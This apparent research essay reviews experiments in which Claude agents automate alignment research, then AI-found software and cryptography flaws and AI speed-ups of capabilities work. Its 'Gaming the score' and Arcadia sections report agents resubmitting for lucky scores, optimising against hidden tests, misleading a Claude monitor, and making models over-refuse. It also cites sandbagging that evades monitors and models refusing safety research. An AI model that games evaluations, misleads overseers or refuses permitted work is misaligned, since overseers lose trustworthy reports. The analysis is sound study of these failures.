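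Still, the failure fits a pattern the researchers themselves describe. Agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given, and the resulting methods stop working where those features are missing. Even methods that exploited quirks of the mathematics and programming data passed tests on harder questions from the same subjects, so the researchers recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

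### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 an overlapping team gave agents a more practical task. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrain small open models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. All ten already had public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases.

Each run began with four agents surveying the published research. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method and explain it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate Claude monitor read the code and rejected it if it broke the rules, such as by using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared a forum and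 a leaderboard, as in April.

The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores on them with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40%, not 50%, and a method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero. This stops agents from neglecting the hardest benchmark.

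| Failure | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
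| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
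| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the original model in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and scores the replies. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the April study had, although the largest model tested was still small, at 14 billion parameters.

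### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working that long would cost roughly $130, excluding processors. The people earned $150 an hour and could spend up to eight hours on an idea.

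On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But 85% is the average of the agents' best methods over several runs, while 20% is the average of all six human proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The working conditions differed too. People submitted written plans and never saw them run, so they couldn't fix a plan that scored zero for damaging the model's general abilities too much. The agents could fix such problems and try again, and their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They add that researchers at leading labs might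 have produced stronger ideas than this group did.

The best human and agent ideas for reducing deception were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. Repeated testing is a good way to find refinements like this. The human researcher had also worried about models that contradict users by reflex, but could only guess at the right safeguards.

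In another test, the researchers gave 30 fresh runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, at least on jailbreaks, because the agents converged on one family of methods within about 20 attempts. Different starting directions had helped a lot in April, so the value of human guidance seems to depend on the task. It may also depend on how much the agents have read beforehand, since in August even the agents without a human starting idea began with a survey of human research.

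### Retraining a stronger Claude

The experiment closest to what an AI company would want from automated alignment used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to fix. The early version had some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap across ten failures at once, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

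Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure is hard to interpret, because the production procedure has to make the model behave well in every situation, not just the ten the experiment measured. In the main experiments Petri was an independent check, but here Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose its solutions, so the 65% partly measures how well Sonnet 5 had adapted to the test. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive further extensive reinforcement learning.

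The researchers also meant the experiment to resemble a future in which each model helps align a more capable successor. They put Sonnet 5 only slightly below Opus 4.8, at 156 versus 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The result shows that a model can do useful alignment work on a slightly more capable one, but it gives little information about larger gaps, where the weaker model might not recognise its successor's failures.

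### What the scores leave out

Some of the safety gains came with losses in general capability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but their tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The method that nearly eliminated reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. In the retitled report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the researchers changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

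Agents also needed several good tests. In one experiment on jailbreaks, there were three teams of eight agents, and each team saw scores from only one benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, and two of the three typically closed around 70% to 80% of the gap. On the benchmarks they hadn't seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average. Many of the rejected methods scored well by making the model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones.

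The same shortcut appeared in week-long runs on two larger open models, where agents tackled ten failures together. They closed 21.6% of the gap on the 32-billion-parameter model and 38.7% on the 72-billion-parameter one. One rejected method had scored 48% on the smaller model, but it made the model refuse too much. This problem affected 69 of the 73 methods that the checks rejected in that run. The researchers had anticipated it and installed a check, without which the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with an excellent safety score.

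Higher scores didn't always mean safer behaviour. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the original model scored 7.5 for deception, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Nearly all of the improvement came by the middle of the leaderboard. The researchers warn that eight methods are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, the agents spent many of their later hours raising the score without improving the model much.

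### Gaming the score

Agents cheated in both studies. In April, some found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, so they no longer needed the teacher. Others kept whichever random variation happened to score best, or used the scoring server to work out some of the hidden test answers. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

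In August, the researchers had Claude review the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted essentially the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some records involved more than one of these. Only one cheating entry reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result.

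The low rate is encouraging, but it includes only the cheating the monitor caught. The monitor and the agents were both Claude, and the monitor relied partly on the agents describing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating for now but warns that this may not hold for future models. A March 2025 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* already found that models could deliberately do poor work on machine-learning experiments without simple AI monitors noticing.

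A low average rate of cheating can also be misleading when people keep only the best result. If cheating raises scores, even a few undetected cheats could end up at the top of a leaderboard, where people look for methods to use. Checking the winner is therefore more useful than knowing the overall rate. The August results are more trustworthy than a leaderboard alone because the winning methods also passed tests that the agents hadn't been able to optimise against.

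### What the agents did and what people supplied

These experiments relied heavily on the agents' coding skill. Agents turned ideas into working training programs, ran them, found out why they failed and tried again, hundreds of times. Without that skill, neither team could have tested so many methods in a few days. When Chen and colleagues stopped agents from reading one another's results, the score on sycophancy fell from 23% to 17%. They ran each condition only once, so this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that the agents gained a lot from building on one another's experiments.

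The agents also made some real research decisions. On sycophancy, agents restricted to ordinary training on example answers never closed more than 6% of the gap, even when they could construct any examples they wanted. Agents that could choose any method reached 26%. Most of the difference came from a technique that trains the model to stay close to the answers of a frozen copy of itself. So choosing the right kind of training mattered more than producing more data, and the agents chose well. But they mostly chose from the literature, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy used one published approach.

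These results bear on Leike's view that the scarce skill in alignment is deciding what to work on. The agents were good at deciding what to try next once they had a score to improve, but people chose the problems and the measures. The agents weren't asked to decide whether weak-to-strong supervision was worth studying or which ten failures matter most. People also read samples from each benchmark by hand, removed patterns that would have given answers away, hid some tests and wrote the rules that the monitors enforced. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good evaluations.

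If they are right, better coding agents will soon stop making much difference unless they can help to design evaluations too. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends on how much of the work agents can do as well as how fast they do it. The agents did their share very fast, but nobody measured how large that share is across alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division of labour in the early stages of automation. Agents improve scores, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and judge what the evidence means for safety. They also point out that apparently routine jobs contain many small judgements, such as what behaviour to look for or how to interpret a conversation. They expect mistakes to be much harder to catch in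 research that has no clear score. *Alignment is not solved* reports little progress in training models for such work.

OpenAI describes a similar limit across its research, which covers much more than alignment. According to Fortune (2026), the company said people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed to agents.

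### Results from other groups

Arcadia Impact's alignment team has run experiments with groups of four to six Claude agents, and its account is less reassuring. The team's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs, each with a different kind of measure. Agents submitted findings to a leaderboard, and a typical run of about 16 hours produced a couple of hundred submissions. To find out what an agent was doing, the researchers copied its conversation partway through and asked the copy about its goals.

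In one run, agents had to teach a model combinations of invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Questioning revealed behaviour the researcher hadn't noticed: one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, another had started optimising directly against the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical versions to benefit from random variation. None of this spoiled the overall result.

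The second run went best because its measure was flawed. Agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, and they reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could not raise the score further, they invented harder tests and used them to develop better methods. Much the same thing happened when the team repeated the run with one fewer agent. This suggests that agents can design useful measures, at least when the purpose of the task is clear, and not only raise their scores on measures that people give them. It also suggests that a score can distract them from that purpose.

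The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. An AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a higher score. The researchers told them to do proper research, but the agents went back to chasing the score. Agents in a later run with a different Claude model did the same. The team acknowledges that the task may have encouraged cheating by fixing the conclusion in advance.

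Telling agents about a hidden test may reduce the problem. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agents that were writing software to analyse recordings of Quran recitation. Under identical instructions, one leading agent looked for general solutions even when this lowered its score, while another memorised the examples that determined its score. The second agent stopped memorising after the researchers added one paragraph disclosing a separate hidden test. But a reader of Arcadia's post tried something similar on an image-processing task with less success. Claude was told that a hidden test would decide its true score, but still spent the last 13 of its 20 submissions trying different random seeds.

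Academic groups have also found that agents trail experts on some research tasks. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can do interpretability research with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. The agents remained substantially behind an expert reference. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied the creation of new benchmarks, people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The researchers also found that current agents weren't good enough at locating cheating in research work. Both findings are awkward for a plan in which agents do the searching and also check the results, because people designed the benchmarks and found the cheats in Anthropic's experiments.

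Some models may be reluctant to help at all. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an imagined AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. Refusal is easier to deal with than sabotage because the missing work is obvious, but a model that refuses doesn't contribute any labour.

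Even when agents cooperate, people have to understand what they produce. Wen and colleagues could easily follow their agents' methods, and in the August study each agent had to explain its method in a short paper before testing it. Arcadia's agents, which had no such requirement, used increasingly private shorthand as their runs went on, until the researchers struggled to tell what a submission was about. Arcadia expects agents' work to become harder to understand within months, as agents take on longer projects and produce more than anyone can read.

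## What coding skill has done for security work

Today's coding agents have found thousands of security flaws. Security work suits them better than most alignment research does because it often has a built-in test. An agent that suspects a flaw in a program can run the program and see whether it fails as expected.

### How coding skill becomes security skill

Many security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that Claude has found in open-source software. One was in NSS, a library that handles encrypted connections. The code set a limit of 22 for a list that could hold 23 items, so the last item could be written into memory meant for something else. Finding a mistake like this requires identifying an assumption in the code and checking whether it holds in the rest of the program, as programmers do when they debug their own work.

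Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Claude Mythos Preview's security skills to its coding and reasoning. Mythos Preview also had the highest scores of any model so far on a range of coding tests. These results don't prove that coding skill alone was responsible, but coding and security work overlap so much that it would be odd for a model to be excellent at one and poor at the other.

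Attackers benefit for the same reason. Until someone understands a flaw, attack and defence require the same work. After that, the defender has to fix the code without breaking anything else and get the fix to every user, while the attacker needs only one machine that doesn't have it yet. But defenders can search their own code before releasing it, and a good fix removes the flaw permanently. A better agent therefore helps whichever side gets it first and can act on its findings.

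### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to get Mythos Preview to defenders first. In April 2026 it announced the model but did not release it to the public, because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations whose software many people depend on. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access.

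They could use the model to examine their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. It also donated $4 million to open-source organisations. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme with three tiers of access that security professionals could apply to join.

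Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported its first results in a May update. Within weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

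The largest figure, ten thousand, is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, because Anthropic has withheld the details of most of the flaws to keep attackers from using them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that something about the data seemed "fishy" and objected to having to take the company's word. His objection is reasonable, but so is Anthropic's decision to follow an industry convention of waiting 90 days after discovery before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

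There is more evidence about Anthropic's separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects. By May, reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and that severe. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for a security company, also cites the maintainer of the widely used program curl, who received five findings and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Even if the partners' figures exaggerate severity as much as Claude's ratings did, they would still include more than 5,000 serious flaws.

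### Why patching became the bottleneck

A flaw is still dangerous after someone finds it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, records the dashboard's totals for May, so readers can measure the progress of repairs since then.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
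| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Although the share of flaws that were patched doubled, the number waiting for a patch tripled. Maintainers received about 149 new reports a week and patched about 23 flaws. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if no new reports arrived. These figures exclude flaws in partners' own software, for which the dashboard has no repair count.

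The backlog begins before maintainers hear about a flaw. By November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so many may be false alarms or duplicates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of the reviewed findings. Anthropic had sent them another 3,225 without an independent check.

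People have to reproduce each confirmed flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch. In May, a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Delay also wastes effort. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

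The repair figures are probably too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. They were also inconsistent when Garrity examined them, with 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger. But an undercount would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Making one part of the job more than ten times faster left the total speed limited by the parts that people still do, as Amdahl's law predicts.

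Companies that own their code can patch it much faster. Anthropic sells a tool, Claude Security, that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on public sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws, about thirty times the weekly rate of the open-source programme. Microsoft's monthly security update also grew sharply, from a twelve-month average of 93 fixes (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday March 2026*) to 570 (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*). Microsoft was a Glasswing partner, but the totals don't show how many of the flaws AI found.

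This makes the security case for a lead in coding weaker than the ten thousand flaws suggest. A more skilled model can find subtler flaws and write better patches, and many partners already use Mythos Preview for both. But for open-source software, the scarcest resource is the time of people who can check and accept a repair. Anthropic recognised this in June, when it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

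### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography can fail because programmers implement a method incorrectly or because the mathematics behind it is weaker than anyone knew. Claude first found implementation mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude had also found weaknesses in the mathematics.

The more important one was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute CWI were among its designers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers built HAWK to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST and had survived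 two rounds of expert review over two years.

Mythos Preview found a better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher working with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped manage the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its original security, which removed much of its appeal.

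Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next morning, about 17 hours later according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). They could act so quickly because nobody was using the scheme yet and there were no devices to update.

Checking was also easy in this case, because anyone could run the attack and see it work. A second result was harder to check. Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack doesn't threaten the full cipher. Two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that the improvement was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck in cryptography too.

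On 30 November, Anthropic published results that concern two standards people are already adopting, NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are also designed to resist quantum computers. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions. Certain problems about these grids seem extremely hard to solve without a secret key. To save space and time, the two standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which Anthropic's new quantum algorithm exploits.

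The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. If n is the size of each structured part of the lattice and the number of parts is fixed, the running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. This growth is faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than exponential, so increasing n adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. The two standards, however, keep n at 256 and gain security by using more parts. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions this way. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are far out of reach.

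The panel expects researchers to improve the algorithm soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing their highest practical security levels, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly. These precautions are easier to take now, while engineers are still installing the standards, than they would be once every phone and bank depended on one scheme. NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards and urged a faster move to them. Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Other results in the same release strengthened the case for lattices without the extra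 structure, which might give defenders a safer alternative.

A separate discovery affects cryptography that people use now. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, using unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and see no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. But in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), a British official confirms that the discovery is new and valid.

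Replacing cryptography in use is much slower than withdrawing HAWK. Anthropic and OpenAI are wealthy, have excellent engineers and knew about the problem in advance, but even they plan to take until the middle of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards. That is several years sooner than they had intended, and they plan to finish critical systems before then. The episode also bears on how much one company's lead matters, because defenders would have received the warning even if only one of the two companies had looked.

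### How long the head start lasts

A lead here gives defenders time with a tool that attackers lack. How much time depends largely on how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the best of these trailed closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

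Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. If attackers match it after the average gap of six to seven months, they will do so between early October and early November. This is only a rough guide, because the gap for a particular model may differ from the average, and attackers may also misuse closed models. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

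The estimated six-month head start is long enough to patch a single flaw and get the fix to users, but not to clear the open-source backlog. If a maintainer learns of a flaw at once and patches it in two weeks, and users take the usual 45 days to update, the process takes about two months. On 2 November, near the end of the head start, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch, and clearing them at the recent pace would take about seven times as long as the head start. An extra month of lead would allow roughly 100 more patches, while doubling the patching rate over the original six months would add about 600. This suggests that paying for more maintainers and reviewers may protect more software than a longer lead would.

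For some flaws, the head start ends even sooner. Open-source developers usually publish a fix before it reaches users, and the fix can reveal the flaw, so an attacker no longer needs a model good enough to find it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

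Many attackers don't need new flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because capable open models are cheap (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said none of the flaws these attackers used were new. Finding thousands more does little for an organisation that hasn't installed patches for the flaws already known.

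The head start also requires the leading company to hold its model back. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, attackers could have tried to get around its safeguards the same day. Supporters of the strategy therefore have a good argument for wanting a cautious company to reach such skills first, provided it accepts the lost sales. But the restriction works only while others lack a comparable model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had already made it impossible to keep these skills from malicious users.

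### Protecting the models themselves

Better security for banks and browsers is valuable, but the case for counting it as AI safety work depends partly on whether it also protects AI models. The open-source projects that Anthropic searched support much of its own infrastructure, so some of the repairs make its systems harder to break into. Moving its cryptography to the new standards may also help. The dashboard also lists flaws in runc and Firecracker, two programs that separate software from the rest of the computer it runs on. AI developers need this separation to keep an agent inside its sandbox, so repairing such flaws helps contain a misbehaving agent as well as keep thieves out.

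A thief can also use a stolen password, an employee's help or a careless setting, and software patches don't remove those risks. For example, human error and a badly configured publishing system made Anthropic's draft blog post about Mythos public before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The leak exposed the post, not the model, but a mistake elsewhere could do far more harm. Agents can help with some of these problems. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

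A lead also makes theft more rewarding. Stealing the weights of Mythos Preview in April would have ended the defenders' head start that day. Patch counts are little help in judging whether Anthropic could stop a capable and determined thief, who needs only one way in, however many flaws have been repaired.

A customer can misuse a model without stealing it, by asking for harmful help through an ordinary account. Preventing that depends on safeguards in the model and on monitoring. Developers of open-weight models can't enforce such safeguards after release. In tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fixing software flaws still limits the harm such a model can do, because it leaves fewer flaws to exploit, but it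 offers no similar protection against someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

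## What the same skills have done for capabilities research

The agents that retrained misbehaving models and found flaws in browsers can also help build their successors. Whether safety work still finishes in time depends on c, the factor by which AI speeds up capabilities research. Nobody can observe c directly, because that would require knowing how much progress the same researchers would have made without AI. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and measure how much people produce or how well Claude does particular tasks. There is less evidence on how fast the models improve, which is closer to the quantity in the ratio condition.

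### Code and self-reported output

Favaro and Clark's essay gives the most detailed figures. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The 80% is probably too low, because the company's method of tracing authorship has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. But the figure only measures who wrote the code, not the time engineers still spend directing Claude and reviewing each change.

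Code per engineer is a better guide to speed. It stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

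Anthropic also polled its research teams in March 2026. The 130 respondents estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, counting only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

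### Why these figures overstate progress

When code takes little effort to write, people write code they would once have considered a waste of time. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had never given anyone four years to do it, which suggests that the fixes were worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Output has grown outside Anthropic too. Programmers saved about one billion sets of changes to GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were on course for roughly 14 billion in a year. This increase is unlikely to mean that programmers had become fourteen times as productive.

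Code that passes a test may still be poor. METR's *Notes*, short research updates from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed automatic tests on a standard set of real software bugs. This is a reason to distrust benchmark scores as a measure of useful work. It doesn't mean that half of Anthropic's merged code is bad, since that code has already been accepted. Many Anthropic staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

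Even good code is only part of a researcher's job. In another of the notes, METR's Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done. A simple model shows where such a number comes from. Let a be the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before agents arrived, and suppose that code and other work can partly stand in for each other. If code output rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, then:

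research output rises by a factor of M^a

With M = 8 and a = 0.5, the factor is 2.8. If coding took only 30% of the time (a = 0.3), the factor is 1.9. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold (M = 4), and the factor is 2.0 with a still at 0.5.

The result is even lower if code is useful only in fixed proportion to everything else. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding can then at most double their output, by Amdahl's law, and needs only twice as much code to do so. If the company merges eight times as much code, three-quarters of it adds nothing to research. Anthropic's situation is probably somewhere between these cases, but we can't tell where from the eightfold increase.

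People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Agents have since improved enough that a slowdown is no longer likely, but the experiment is still a reason to doubt self-estimates. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

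By July, METR (2026) could compare two self-reported estimates, about 4x from Anthropic and about 2x from a METR study. Both sources urged great caution. METR would prefer to compare researchers working with and without AI, but says such an experiment is very difficult to run accurately. The self-estimates have kept rising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff who voted in informal Slack polls in October said, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

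### Running experiments and choosing them

Two of Anthropic's tests measure research skill directly. In the first, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The new model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

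Anthropic warns against reading this as a 52-fold speed-up in real training. The factor depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers at a frontier lab have already removed most of the inefficiencies that are easy to fix from the code they use every day. The comparison between models is more informative, because every model starts from the same code. Within a year, Claude went from slightly below what a person achieves in half a day to far above it, though nobody reports what a person could achieve in a month.

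METR raises similar doubts in its July note about benchmarks in which agents improve training algorithms. Most of these benchmarks either have no human score for comparison or have one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work. An agent might also do well on textbook problems but have little to add to algorithms that experts have already refined. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people and agents compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, have other problems. 4o4-ai's summary of METR's analysis points out that agents may have seen the winning ideas in their training data, that failed attempts are not made public, and that a model with 124 million parameters may behave differently from a frontier model.

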